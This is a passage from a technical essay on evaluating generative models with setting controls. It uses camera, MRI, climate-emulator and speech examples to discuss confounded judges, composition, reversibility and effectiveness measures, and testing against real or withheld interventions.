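The superscript means that the tester applies the model m times in a row, which makes small corruptions easier to see.

Reversibility tests whether the picture comes back when the user changes the settings and then restores them. One such cycle is p̂(x, c, c*) = f̂(f̂(x, c, c*), c*, c), and

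reversibility⁽ᵐ⁾ = d(x, p̂⁽ᵐ⁾(x, c, c*))

Both distances are zero for a perfect score. Effectiveness tests whether the requested change happened. The tester changes only setting k, and a judge Ĵₖ reads that setting from the result:

effectivenessₖ = dₖ(Ĵₖ(f̂ₖ(x, cₖ, cₖ*)), cₖ*)

Here dₖ is the judge's accuracy if the setting is a category, or its absolute error if the setting is a number. The tester can also apply judges for the other settings to get an off-target measure.

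Composition cannot reveal a confound because it tests the model with the control unchanged. Reversibility misses errors that the reverse edit undoes. If opening the aperture makes a large-camera picture look like a phone picture, and closing it restores the original exactly, the distance between the original and the restored picture is zero even though the first edit was wrong. Reversibility can also penalise a good control, because blur destroys fine detail and a model that goes from f/8 to f/2 and back may have to invent what was lost. Detecting the confound must therefore rely on effectiveness, which depends on the judge used to measure it.

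Two deliberately bad models show why a tester needs more than one of these measures. On coloured digits, Monteiro and colleagues found that returning every picture unchanged gave perfect composition and reversibility, but the judge detected the requested digit only 10.5% of the time. A model that generated a new picture without using the original produced the requested digit 97.1% of the time, but its composition distance was 19.0, compared with 6.0 for the same model used properly.

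### Digits with a confounded hue

Monteiro and colleagues also tested what happens when the judge is trained on confounded data. They coloured handwritten digits so that each digit's hue, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a mean of digit/10 + 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. In one version of the data, every picture followed this rule, so many combinations of digit and hue were missing. In another, 1% of the pictures received a random hue, so every combination could occur. The test digits always had random hues.

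A judge trained on digits with random hues identified 99.18% of the test digits, compared with 90.67% for a judge trained on the confounded digits with 1% exceptions. The second judge's accuracy rose to 96.70% when the researchers resampled its training data by drawing digit and hue independently and then picking a picture with that combination.

The judges trained without exceptions did far worse. The table shows their scores for three variational autoencoders (VAEs), an older type of generator that compresses a picture into a few numbers and reconstructs it. The VAEs differ in the distribution they assume for pixel values and in a penalty weight, β. The researchers trained each VAE on the confounded digits, with and without resampling, then used it to change the digit while keeping the hue. Hue error is a percentage of the full hue scale.

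| Model | Resampled training data | Hue error, unbiased judge | Digit accuracy, unbiased judge | Digit accuracy, biased judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli, β = 1 | No | 10.74 | 97.12% | 53.77% |
| Bernoulli, β = 2 | No | 10.36 | 98.94% | 48.34% |
| Normal, β = 5 | No | 14.17 | 94.74% | 57.65% |
| Bernoulli, β = 1 | Yes | 6.38 | 96.94% | 49.83% |
| Bernoulli, β = 2 | Yes | 6.44 | 95.76% | 46.48% |
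| Normal, β = 5 | Yes | 7.54 | 95.35% | 43.86% |

The biased judge gave its highest digit score, 57.65%, to the model that the unbiased judge rated worst on both digit and hue. This is probably because the model changed the hue along with the digit, and the biased judge was using the hue to predict the digit. Resampling reduced the hue error of all three models but also lowered their digit scores from the biased judge. Only the normal VAE's drop, from 57.65% to 43.86%, is larger than the variation between training runs.

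Monteiro and colleagues conclude that biased judges changed the overall ranking of the models only slightly. They averaged each model's rank over four scores (digit and hue, after changing either one), and for these six models the average ranks moved by a mean of 0.83 places. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the biased judge left the models almost tied, with average ranks between 3 and 4. A judge that gave all six the same rank would also have moved them by a mean of 0.83 places. Resampling the judge's training data didn't change these average ranks, because resampling cannot supply missing combinations.

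The reassurance holds better when the data include exceptions. In that case, the average rank of eight models moved by 0.75 places, compared with the 1.19 places it would have moved in a complete tie. The judge remained informative even when only 1% of pictures had a random hue.

### The same measures on newer models

*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) compared several types of generator on digits, faces and brain scans. It used the measures above except reversibility, which it left out because some edits cannot be undone. It added realism and minimality, which checks that an edit changes no more than it needs to. It measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures.

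A confound can affect both effectiveness and realism in this benchmark. The benchmark trains its judges on the observed data, so they can pick up whatever varied with an attribute. FID can give a confounded generator a better score than a correct one when the real pictures come from the archive. In the two-aperture example, the confounded generator's f/2 pictures match the archive's exactly, while the correct generator makes far too many large-camera pictures to match.

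Melistas and colleagues also supplement the pixel distance in composition with a distance computed by a trained network, because pixel differences are not very informative for complex photographs. Monteiro and colleagues had rejected such distances because they have the same weaknesses as learned judges. Both concerns are reasonable, and reporting both distances takes little extra work.

*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) applied all three measures to diffusion models. Raising the guidance weight from 1.5 to 3 in one model increased digit accuracy from 97.46% to 99.90%, but it also increased the composition distance from 0.34% to 1.20% of the brightness range and the reversibility distance from 2.53% to 3.17%. A developer who looked only at effectiveness would keep raising the weight. An earlier diffusion model in the comparison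 had the best reversibility distance, 1.31%, but produced the requested digit only 17.02% of the time, because it barely changed the picture.

Rasal and colleagues used a trained classifier for the digit but measured the thickness, slant and intensity of its strokes with fixed formulas, which cannot learn that thick strokes usually accompany some other property. No such formulas were available for faces, so classifiers scored smiling and glasses. In preliminary experiments, adding or removing a smile sometimes caused hair loss or removed a person's glasses. The glasses classifier could detect the missing glasses, but neither classifier measured hair.

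Generated samples can also score higher than real ones because they exaggerate the attribute being measured. On celebrity faces, Monteiro and colleagues' smile classifier had an F1 score (which combines missed and false detections) of 0.934 on real photographs and 0.984 on generated faces when the model kept very little of the original picture. Errors in the labels of the real photographs may explain part of the gap, but the generated smiles may also be more stereotyped than real ones. When generated samples outscore real ones, a tester should check for exaggeration before treating the higher score as evidence of better control.

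### Blur and brightness

A formula can't learn a confound from an archive, but it may respond to more than the property it is supposed to measure. Signal energy, which Shrivastava and colleagues used in their aperture test, is the sum of the squared pixel values. Per pixel, it equals

energy = mean² + variance

Defocus averages neighbouring pixels, which lowers the variance and barely changes the mean. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that blurring lowers the energy for a scene at a single depth. They also compared about 5,000 pairs of real photographs, each pair showing the same scene at f/16 and f/1.8. The f/16 photograph had more energy in 96% of pairs, and in the rest the difference in defocus was negligible.

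Those pairs differ by more than six stops, but the aperture test compares neighbouring settings about one stop apart, where a small change in brightness can affect the energy more than the blur does. For example, a hypothetical image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04 has an energy of 0.5² + 0.04 = 0.29 per pixel. If defocus halves the variance, the energy falls to 0.27. Brightening the defocused image by 5% multiplies its energy by 1.05², which gives about 0.298. The blurrier image then has more energy than the sharp one, so the test counts the change as an error. A 3.7% increase in brightness would be enough to cause this.

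A control that fails to change the blur can just as easily score well. If it darkened every picture by 1% per stop as the aperture opened, without blurring anything, it would lower the energy at each step and score 100%.

Subtracting the mean before squaring leaves the variance, and dividing by the squared mean removes the effect of brightness:

relative detail = variance / mean²

| Invented image | Mean | Variance | Energy per pixel | Relative detail |
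|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.500 | 0.040 | 0.290 | 0.16 |
| Defocused | 0.500 | 0.020 | 0.270 | 0.08 |
| Defocused, then 5% brighter | 0.525 | 0.022 | 0.298 | 0.08 |

This works if brightening multiplies every pixel by the same factor. The tester should therefore undo the tone curve that image files normally apply, and exclude areas that have turned pure white.

Noise also adds variance that has nothing to do with focus. In the invented archive, phone noise of 5 grey levels out of 255 has a variance of about 0.0004, against 0.00006 for a large camera's 2 levels. The difference hardly matters beside a total variance of 0.02, but it matters more if the tester measures only the finest detail, where blur has its strongest effect. The tester can estimate the noise on a flat part of the picture and subtract its variance.

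Relative detail still depends on what the picture shows, so it is only useful for comparing pictures of the same scene. To convert it to a blur width for the response table, one can blur a sharp version of the scene with discs of known width and record the relative detail for each width. The measurement should cover only the background, since a wider aperture should leave the subject in focus.

These objections affect some scores in the aperture test more than others. Shrivastava and colleagues' own model blurs a finished picture with a disc that leaves its average brightness almost unchanged, so exposure can explain little of its high score. Camera Settings as Tokens and SDXL with the settings in its prompt both generate a new picture for each aperture. Random changes in brightness would push their scores towards 50%, so some of their apparent failure may come from the measurement.

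### Scoring a generator with its own embedding

MR-SYNTH, the brain-scan generator of Avci and colleagues, raises the problem of shared measurements in a different form. It is conditioned on a vector from the sentence encoder of MR-CLIP, the same pair of scan and sentence encoders that the researchers used to flag bad records. They then score the generated scan by passing it through MR-CLIP's scan encoder and comparing the resulting vector with the condition.

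The researchers use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Real scans had an average similarity of 0.370 (standard deviation 0.17) to their own metadata, and generated scans reached that level at guidance weights of 4 to 6. The similarity between generated and real scans peaked at 0.318 (standard deviation 0.21) at a weight of 6, which the researchers use for generation. These figures come from 30 test subjects.

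The scores show that the information in the condition reaches the generated scan, which is an achievement for a model that controls whole brain volumes. But they cannot show which visible feature carries it. If most scans with long echo times came from one scanner, MR-CLIP may have placed that scanner's texture close to "long echo time". A generator that added the texture would then score well even if it got the contrast wrong. When the same people were scanned on several scanners, the scanner hardware accounted for 46.1% of the variance in MR-CLIP's scan vectors, so the vectors do contain scanner information.

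The vectors also encode the timings only coarsely. When Avci and colleagues estimated the settings from the vectors of whole volumes, the average error was about 11 ms for echo time and 855 ms for repetition time. A similarity score is therefore a poor way to check whether requesting an echo time of 90 ms gave a different result from requesting 95 ms.

Avci and colleagues also provide evidence that does not depend on MR-CLIP to evaluate the images. They varied the echo time from 10 to 140 ms, keeping the repetition time at 4,500 ms and the starting noise unchanged, and measured the average brightness of each tissue over five images per setting. White and grey matter darkened more than the fluid around the brain. MRI physics predicts this, because the signal from fluid fades much more slowly.

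A second sweep raised the repetition time from 10 to 10,000 ms with the echo time held at 12 ms. The fluid was dark at short repetition times and bright above 2,000 ms, again as expected. But white and grey matter stayed fairly bright at the shortest times, when they should have given almost no signal. The researchers suggest that the clinical scans used for training had been rescaled, for instance because scanners adjust their amplification before recording. This is plausible, and if it is right, the control shows what clinical scans typically look like at each repetition time with the amplification already adjusted. The lowest setting is also impossible for an ordinary scan, since an echo at 12 ms would arrive after the next pulse at 10 ms.

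Together, the sweeps are good evidence that the appearance of generated scans changes in the direction MRI physics predicts, with the tissues in the predicted order. A numerical check would show whether the size of the change is also right.

### Checking echo time against the signal equation

For a basic spin-echo scan, a common type of MRI scan, the signal from a tissue is approximately

S = M₀ × (1 − e^(−TR/T₁)) × e^(−TE/T₂)

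TR is the repetition time and TE the echo time. M₀ covers the amount of hydrogen in the tissue and the scanner's amplification. T₁ describes how fast the tissue recovers between pulses, and T₂ how fast its signal fades after a pulse. If only the echo time changes, everything except the last factor cancels. For a tissue with a T₂ of 80 ms, raising the echo time from 20 to 100 ms should leave

S(100) / S(20) = e^(−(100 − 20)/80) = e^(−1) ≈ 0.37

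or 37% of the original signal. To test a generator, one requests both echo times with the same seed and all other inputs fixed, then compares the average brightness in the same patch of tissue. The equation contains nothing learned from the archive, so a scanner's texture cannot make a wrong result pass.

A change of amplification between the two images would spoil the comparison. Dividing the tissue's brightness by the fluid's in the same image cancels the change, because the same amplification applies to both. If the fluid has a T₂ of 2,000 ms, its signal falls to 96%, so the ratio should fall to 0.368 / 0.961 = 38%.

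| Echo time | Tissue signal, relative to 20 ms | Tissue-to-fluid ratio, relative to 20 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 100% | 100% |
| 40 ms | 78% | 79% |
| 60 ms | 61% | 62% |
| 80 ms | 47% | 49% |
| 100 ms | 37% | 38% |

With several echo times, the tester can also estimate T₂ from the generated images. The logarithm of the tissue signal should fall linearly with echo time, with a slope of −1/T₂. Because T₂ is a property of the tissue, the estimate should stay about the same when the tester repeats the sweep at another long repetition time or names another scanner of the same field strength. If the fitted T₂ jumps from 80 to 120 ms when only the manufacturer's name changes, the echo-time control is also changing something other than echo time.

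The equation assumes that the echo time is much shorter than the repetition time, that no extra inversion pulse precedes the scan, and that pixel brightness is proportional to the signal. Many clinical scans follow the curve only roughly because they collect several echoes after each pulse and record one effective echo time. It therefore makes sense to run the check first on real scans of one person at several echo times, processed in the same way as the training data. If brightness in those scans falls to 42%, that is a fairer target for the generator than 37%.

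### Validating a judge

Many properties have no equation, and a learned judge may be the only practical choice. Its accuracy on the generator's archive is not enough to validate it, as the phone-recognising judge shows. These rules catch most of the failures described above:

- Test the judge on equal numbers of pictures from every combination of setting and confound, and report each combination separately. With 250 photographs in each cell, the phone-recognising judge would be right for every phone at f/2 and every large camera at f/8, and wrong for all the others. Its accuracy would fall from 96% to 50%.
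- Collect enough examples of the rare combinations. If a judge is right on 16 of the 20 phone pictures at f/8, its true accuracy there could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.
- Alter the confound in real pictures and check that the reading stays the same. For a judge of blur, one can add noise, raise the saturation or brighten the picture by 5%. Then blur the picture by a known amount and check that the reading follows.
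- Keep the judge separate from the generator. It should not share the generator's training archive or the embedding that supplies the condition. A different archive is only a partial safeguard, because people use phones at wide apertures everywhere.
- Ask people to label a sample of the generated pictures. A judge that is accurate on photographs may misread the flaws of a generator.
- Use one judge to choose the guidance weight or the version of the model, and another to report the final score. Otherwise the choice will favour whatever errors the judge makes.

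If the judge fails on balanced data, resampling or reweighting its training pictures may help, as long as they include every combination. If some combinations are missing, someone has to take new pictures. For a judge of aperture, this can mean photographing each scene from a tripod at both apertures in the same light, then repeating this with a different kind of camera. A phone with a fixed aperture cannot take a true f/8 picture, so the judge's readings for that combination remain untested.

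## Testing against interventions kept out of training

Developers usually test a model on a random share of the archive kept out of training. These photographs have the same associations as the training data, so a model that learns the confound scores better on them, as it does on the validation loss. Suppose a developer checks how closely each model's average blur matches held-out photographs from the invented two-aperture archive. The mean squared error is 2.0 for the confounded model and 13.3 for a model that has learned the true effect. A larger test set of this kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong model.

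### Breaking the association

To reveal a confound, the test data must include settings combined with something other than their usual companions.

| Test data | What the test can support |
|---|---|
| Random share of the archive | The output is typical of the archive at each setting |
| Combinations withheld from training | The model handles those combinations of setting and recorded confound |
| New captures with randomly chosen settings | The average effect is right for the scenes and devices in the test |
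| Paired captures of one scene | The effect is right in single scenes, to within the noise of repeat captures |

Withholding combinations takes little work if the archive already contains them. In the invented archive, a developer could remove the 20 phone pictures at f/8, train the model, request phone pictures at f/8 and compare them with the 20 that were removed. This test requires a model that accepts the kind of camera as an input, and it covers only the links that somebody recorded. The people who took those 20 pictures may also be unusual. A failure may overstate the problem, since a model trained on the full archive would have learned from those 20 examples.

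Withholding one value of the setting is a much weaker test than withholding a combination of setting and camera. Suppose the archive also has pictures at f/4, and their mix of cameras falls between the mixes at f/2 and f/8. A model trained without the f/4 pictures can still match them by interpolating the camera mix along with the aperture.

New captures with randomised settings reveal the average effect even if nobody has listed the confounds, provided the tester keeps every capture. In *WhatIf*, Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) set out when robots can learn from logged actions without randomisation. Besides overlap, this requires a log of everything the robot's controller used to choose its actions. An unrecorded property, such as the mass of a block, matters only if it influenced the choice. Photographers see much more of a scene than the EXIF tags record, so most photographic archives will fail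 this condition.

In a paired capture, someone records the same scene at two settings and changes nothing else. Pairs give a more precise estimate of the average effect than separate scenes do, because both pictures in a pair come from the same camera. In the invented example, with 100 photographs at each aperture and an even mix of cameras, the standard error is about 0.38 pixels for pairs and 0.52 for separate scenes.

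### Average effects and single scenes

A model that gets every average right may still edit individual pictures wrongly, and *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that no amount of unpaired data can rule this out. The paper concerns models that predict the results of actions, such as a boat's change of heading in an unseen current. In its simplest example, a hidden number U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Action a produces U, while action a′ produces U in one possible world and 1 − U in another. Each action's outcomes are uniform in both worlds, so the two worlds look identical in separate trials of the actions. But if a gave 0.9, a′ would have given 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second.

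The same can happen with the two apertures. Suppose an editing model receives a picture taken at f/8 and has to show it at f/2, and that it swaps the two kinds of camera as it does so:

| Picture at f/8 (invented data) | Correct blur at f/2 | Blur from the swapping model |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, 0.5 pixels | 2 (+1.5) | 12 (+11.5) |
| Large-sensor camera, 3 pixels | 12 (+9) | 2 (−1) |
| Average, 1.75 pixels | 7 (+5.25) | 7 (+5.25) |

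The swapping model produces the correct average and spread of blur at both apertures, so it would pass a randomised test that ignored the kind of camera. Yet half of its edits reduce the blur when the user opens the aperture. A single pair from a large camera would expose this error. Separate averages for phones and large cameras would too, but a model could make the same kind of swap with a property that nobody recorded. Yang and colleagues similarly note, in discussing safety, that data on separate actions determine the average benefit of switching actions but not how often the switch does harm.

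Fixing the random seed does not solve this problem. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that a generative model's noise can be relabeled separately for each action without changing the distribution of outcomes for any action. Unpaired training data therefore do not determine which picture at f/2 should share a seed with a given picture at f/8. A sweep with fixed seeds can show whether the model keeps the scene stable, but only comparison with paired pictures or a physical law can show whether the picture changes by the right amount.

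Without pairs, a claim about a single scene needs an assumption about how the setting acts. The paper proposes assuming that the change of action has about the same effect whatever the hidden conditions were. One can then add the average effect to the result that actually occurred:

predicted outcome under a′ = observed outcome + μ(a′) − μ(a)

Here μ is the average outcome that an ordinary model predicts for each action in that situation. If μ is accurate, the mean squared error of this rule equals the variance of the effect from case to case.

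If blur is measured in pixels and the camera is unrecorded, the rule adds 5.25 pixels to every picture's blur, so it predicts 8.25 instead of 12 for the large camera and 5.75 instead of 2 for the phone. The rule is exact when applied to the logarithm of the blur, for the same reason that the additive term in CoInD works on that scale.

Unpaired data can show that the effect varies between pictures. In the invented example, when both cameras are equally common, the blur has a standard deviation of 5 pixels at f/2 and 1.25 pixels at f/8. A constant effect would change the blur of every picture by the same amount and leave the standard deviation unchanged, so the effect must vary, with a standard deviation of at least 5 − 1.25 = 3.75 pixels. Equal standard deviations would not prove that the effect is constant, as the worlds with U and 1 − U show.

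The experiments in *Counterfactual World Models* support the rule for some physical systems. In four simulated environments, applying the rule raised the share of variance explained in the true alternative outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96%. The rule fails when a hidden condition scales the effect of the action, as a worn motor does. To calculate these scores, the researchers needed a simulator that could replay the same event with another action, although the models trained without such pairs.

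### Measuring the real and the generated effect

A test against real interventions takes five steps:

1. Write down the claim, including what should happen to the other settings and which scenes and devices it covers.
2. Capture the test scenes at each setting. Keep every picture of those scenes out of training and out of the choice of guidance weight.
3. Capture some scenes twice at the same setting. Leave the same delay as between different settings, and vary the order so that a gradual change in the light doesn't coincide with the change in setting.
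4. Generate the same comparison with the model, using the same mix of scenes and devices, and measure both sets of pictures with the same method.
5. Compare the sign and size of the effect and the off-target changes.

In the invented example, the tester photographs 100 scenes, each at both f/8 and f/2, using variable-aperture phones for half the scenes and large-sensor cameras for the other half. The tester keeps the ISO fixed and shortens the exposure time at f/2 to cancel the extra light.

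| Property (invented data) | Typical difference between repeats | Real effect, f/8 to f/2 | Model's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background blur, in pixels | 0.3 | +5.25 | −0.5 |
| Noise, in grey levels | 0.2 | 0 | +2.76 |
| Saturation, in points | 0.5 | 0 | +9.2 |

The model's effect on blur has the wrong sign and is about a tenth of the right size. The model also changes noise and saturation, which stay constant in the real pairs. Variation between repeats can't explain any of this, because it averages out to about 0.03 pixels over 100 pairs.

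A smaller discrepancy would need more care. The real effect ranges from 1.5 pixels with a phone to 9 with a large camera. Because of this variation, if the tester had drawn the cameras at random, the 95% interval for the average effect would run from about 4.5 to 6.0 pixels, and a model with an effect of +4.8 would be consistent with it. For a claim about single scenes, the tester should compare the model with each pair separately. The repeat noise of 0.3 pixels then limits how small an error the test can detect.

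### Carbon dioxide and sea surface temperature

Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2) and their colleagues have run such tests on climate models, found a confound and largely removed it. The Ai2 Climate Emulator, or ACE, is a neural network that imitates a conventional climate model called SHiELD. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current state and inputs such as the carbon dioxide concentration. Repeating this step produces years of simulated weather. SHiELD calculates the weather from physics and simulates about 11 years a day, while a 2024 version of ACE simulated about 1,500.

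The earlier versions were deterministic. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version that draws random samples, which makes it a conditioned generative model in the full sense. Its inputs are physical conditions rather than acquisition metadata. The confound came from the historical record, in which carbon dioxide and sea surface temperature rose together, and from the way researchers had designed their simulations, rather than from an instrument.

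ACE2-SHiELD, an earlier emulator, learned from simulations that used the observed sea surface temperature, sea ice and carbon dioxide from 1940 to 2020. In *ACE2-SOM*, Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) trained another emulator on runs of SHiELD with one, two and four times the carbon dioxide level of 1997. They coupled SHiELD to a slab ocean, which treats the upper ocean as a single well-mixed layer, and let each climate settle before collecting the training data, so high carbon dioxide always came with a warm ocean. Since SHiELD is a program, the researchers could set carbon dioxide and ocean temperature independently and calculate the response that the emulator should have reproduced.

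ACE2-SOM did well on a withheld climate with three times the carbon dioxide. Its error was 54% to 96% smaller, depending on the variable, than that of SHiELD run on a coarser grid. In their 2024 study, Clark and colleagues also estimated a noise floor, the difference expected between two separate 50-year sets of SHiELD simulations. They compared 5-year and 10-year stretches with the full 50 years, then extrapolated, assuming that the difference shrinks with the square root of the number of years. ACE2-SOM's error was above this floor for every variable. However, the test did not remove the confound, because the ocean in the tripled climate had also warmed to match.

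An abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide breaks the link between carbon dioxide and ocean temperature, since the ocean takes years to warm in response. In SHiELD, the stratosphere cooled from about 222.5 to 215 kelvin over some 60 days, and the lower atmosphere warmed gradually. In ACE2-SOM, the stratosphere reached its new state in less than 15 days and the lower atmosphere in about 90, as if the ocean had already warmed. The precipitation rate dropped by almost 1 mm a day, roughly ten times as much as in SHiELD. The atmosphere also gained heat that had not entered through its top or bottom, which violates the conservation of energy. The ocean surface warmed at a realistic rate, but only because errors in the separate heat flows cancelled out, so a test of ocean temperature alone would have missed these problems.

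The 2024 study also made an exact pair by changing the carbon dioxide while keeping the state of the atmosphere identical. More carbon dioxide should reduce the infrared radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere and increase the amount reaching the ground, with little effect on other radiation. ACE2-SOM got both changes roughly right. But its predictions also changed for sunlight and for the infrared radiation emitted by the surface, which depends on the surface's temperature and not on carbon dioxide. Clark and colleagues attribute this error to the link between carbon dioxide and ocean temperature in the training data. Training on a simulation with gradually rising carbon dioxide didn't help. It supplied many more carbon dioxide levels, but the ocean still warmed as they rose.

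ACE2-SHiELD failed in a different way. When Clark and colleagues kept carbon dioxide at its 1979 level but let the ocean warm as it had in reality, the emulator's near-surface air temperature rose by only about 0.3 kelvin between 1980 and 2020. They conclude that its predictions depended too much on carbon dioxide and too little on the ocean. When they made the sea surface 4 kelvin warmer everywhere and left carbon dioxide at historical levels, the emulator predicted slight warming over the ocean and cooling over land, while SHiELD predicted warming over both. The confound may not explain all of this error, because an ocean 4 kelvin warmer is also outside the range of the historical training data.

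### The random-CO2 simulations

For the 2026 study, the researchers ran nine new SHiELD simulations of five years each. All nine had the same sea surface temperatures, which rose by 1 kelvin a year on top of the normal seasonal cycle. Every 30 days the carbon dioxide concentration jumped to a new random value:

X = 2ⁿ × X₀

Here n is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2, and X₀ is one, two or four times the 1997 level, with three simulations for each. The concentration therefore ranged from a quarter of the 1997 level to 16 times that level, regardless of the ocean's temperature. The researchers chose 30 days mainly to give the stratosphere time to adjust to each new value.

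They then trained the new emulator on 90 years of data, with 30 years each from the historical simulations, the settled climates and the random-CO2 simulations. For comparison, they trained the same network on 45 historical and 45 settled years. Since the amount of data was equal, any consistent difference between the two should come from the kind of data. The older emulators had trained on 120 years or more.

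| Test | Older emulators | New network without random-CO2 data | New network with random-CO2 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level | Air near the surface warms by only 0.3 K (ACE2-SHiELD) | Reasonable near the surface, but the stratosphere is too cold | Matches SHiELD at both heights |
| Sea surface 4 K warmer | Slight warming over ocean, cooling over land (ACE2-SHiELD) | Some improvement | Root mean square error of 0.22 K |
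| Carbon dioxide abruptly quadrupled | Atmosphere shifts almost at once (ACE2-SOM) | Slower, but still too fast, and in the wrong climate after ten years | Follows SHiELD for the first 90 days and over ten years |

Clark and colleagues trained each version from two random starting points and based their conclusions only on results that held for both. When the emulator was trained without the random-CO2 data, forcing it to conserve energy made its response to quadrupled carbon dioxide more realistic but did not correct it. When trained with those data, the emulator approximately conserved energy even without the constraint.

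The emulator had never seen the simulations used in these tests, but their combinations of CO2 and ocean temperature were not far from its training data. The random-CO2 simulations included oceans up to 5 kelvin warmer, concentrations near today's and many sudden jumps. The results show that the repair works within the range those simulations covered. The abrupt test also averaged 36 simulations that started a month apart, so it supports a claim about the average response, not about the weather on a particular day.

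A tester must state what stays fixed, because that determines whether a change in reflected sunlight is an error. After the quadrupling, clouds in SHiELD decrease within days, and the new emulator correctly predicted that less sunlight would return to space. In the earlier experiment with an identical atmosphere, the clouds could not respond, so a change in reflected sunlight was an error.

The emulator still has problems. Carbon dioxide is the only greenhouse gas that a user can change, and aerosols are not an input. The sea ice does not respond to warming, and the slab ocean has no changing currents. In one of four 1,000-year runs, the climate jumped in year 506, and the air near the surface warmed by 1.6 kelvin over about eight years. Further tests suggest that neither the random-CO2 data nor the energy constraint was the main cause. The emulator also inherits SHiELD's errors. An emulator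 trained only on observations can't be corrected with random-CO2 data, because nobody can randomise the carbon dioxide in the real atmosphere.

### Two voices with only noisy recordings

Hsu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran an early test on withheld combinations in *Hierarchical Generative Modeling for Controllable Speech Synthesis*. They started with clean recordings of 84 professional speakers. They added background noise and echo to all the recordings of one man and one woman, and to a random half of the recordings of every other speaker. They then had the model generate clean speech in that man's and that woman's voices.

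Nobody had labelled the recordings as clean or noisy, but the model learned to represent the difference in a set of internal variables, one of which controlled the noise level. For the two test voices, the generated speech had an estimated signal-to-noise ratio of 17.20, close to the 17.71 of the clean originals. A simpler model that received only the text and the speaker's identity reached 11.56. Listeners rated the naturalness at 4.25 out of 5 for the new model, 2.87 for the simpler one and 4.48 for the originals.

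Software added the noise, so the speaker's voice and delivery stayed the same, and clean originals were available for comparison. But the software also added echo, so the test doesn't separate the effects of the two, and the signal-to-noise ratio may miss leftover echo. The task was easier than most real ones, because the model could learn the difference between clean and noisy speech from the other 82 speakers, who had recordings of both.

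Hsu and colleagues also trained on audiobooks by 1,172 volunteer readers, where the confound was real because many readers always used the same microphone in the same room. For nine readers with noisy recordings, the model's speech had a signal-to-noise ratio of 18.94, up from 11.80 in the originals. To check whether the model had preserved the voices, listeners compared its speech with a real recording of the same reader. They scored the similarity at 3.11 out of 5, against 3.83 for a simpler model that kept the noise. But real recordings of one speaker made under different conditions scored only 3.30 when compared with each other. The listeners had apparently treated matching background noise as a sign of the same voice, much as a learned judge can. Clean recordings of the nine readers would have allowed a direct comparison, but listeners would still have needed samples with matching sound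 conditions.

### The same brains in different scanners

Paired captures in MRI require the same people to travel between scanners. In *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation*, Warrington, Torchi and colleagues (2025) scanned 20 healthy volunteers, each on six of eight scanners at five sites in Oxford and Nottingham. Nine of the volunteers had five more sessions on one of their scanners, which brought the total to 165 sessions. The resource, called ON-Harmony, can therefore also be used to measure how much scans of the same person vary on the same scanner.

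For almost every group of brain measurements, results varied more between scanners than between repeats on one scanner. For some groups, moving a person to another scanner changed the result as much as scanning a different person did. A model meant to show how a brain would look on another scanner should reproduce the differences between scanners, but it need not match a single target scan more closely than a repeat scan does.

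Other things changed along with the scanner. Warrington and colleagues matched the protocols as closely as they could, but the scanners had different head coils and magnetic gradient strengths, and one older scanner needed a different type of sequence for some images. The two Philips scanners received software upgrades during the study, and sixteen radiographers ran the sessions. The first half of the study took more than two years because of the pandemic, long enough for some brain measurements to change, while the second half took six months. The data can therefore support a claim about moving a person from one scanner and its protocol to another, but they can't isolate the effect of the manufacturer or the echo time.

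Avci and colleagues used ON-Harmony to test a method that makes an existing scan look as if it came from another scanner. After conversion, a classifier identified the site correctly for 42% of scans, down from 79%. The average error in predicting a person's age from the scan barely changed, from 8.80 to 8.89 years. These scores suggest that the method removed much of the information about the site and kept information related to age, but a method that gave every scan the same wrong contrast could achieve both. Comparing converted scans with real scans of the same person is therefore more informative, and the method reproduced those real scans better than the alternatives in the study.

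### 200 scenes at different ISO values

In *NumeriKontrol*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2025) photographed 200 scenes with a digital camera at ISO values from 100 to 8000. They used such pictures to train an editor that follows instructions such as increasing the ISO by a given number. Because each scene appears at several ISO values, the editor can't mistake the difference between indoor and outdoor scenes for an effect of ISO, which a model trained on an ordinary archive might do.

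The paper does not report the shutter speed or aperture for these captures, so it is unclear what effect they measure. Going from ISO 100 to 8000 amplifies the signal by a factor of 80. If the other settings stayed fixed, the picture would have become far too bright or started far too dark. If the camera compensated with the shutter, an exposure of 1/10 second would have become 1/800 second. Brightness would have stayed about the same, noise would have increased because less light reached the sensor, and moving objects would have looked sharper. An editor trained on either kind of pair could reproduce it accurately, but its ISO control would have a different effect in each case.

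The same collection of pictures supplied both the training data and a test set of 200 edits, which cover ISO, aperture, white balance, facial expressions and other changes. Xu and colleagues describe the test scenarios as unseen but do not explain whether they kept every picture of a test scene out of training. They scored each edit by how closely it matched the real target picture. On camera settings and similar adjustments, NumeriKontrol had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.7, where higher means a closer match. FLUX.1 Kontext, which left the picture unchanged when asked for a different aperture, scored 19.7, higher than two commercial editors that did alter the picture and scored 18.3 and 13.7. An editor can therefore get a considerable score for leaving a picture unchanged, and the score doesn't measure whether noise rose by the right amount.

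A clearer test of an ISO control would use still scenes, a tripod and constant light. The tester would fix the aperture, let the shutter compensate for each change in ISO, and repeat the first ISO value at the end. The editor would then have to match the noise and brightness of each real pair, and its control would need a label such as "ISO with automatic shutter speed".

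## Repairing a control that fails

A developer whose control fails these tests can repair it in five ways. The most demanding is to collect new data while deliberately varying the setting. If that is impractical, the developer may be able to simulate such data, or to compute the setting's effect with a formula instead of training a network to produce it. These three methods can work even when nobody has identified the confound. The other two, adding the confound as an input and reweighting the data, need no new pictures but correct only recorded confounds.

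### Photographing each scene at several settings
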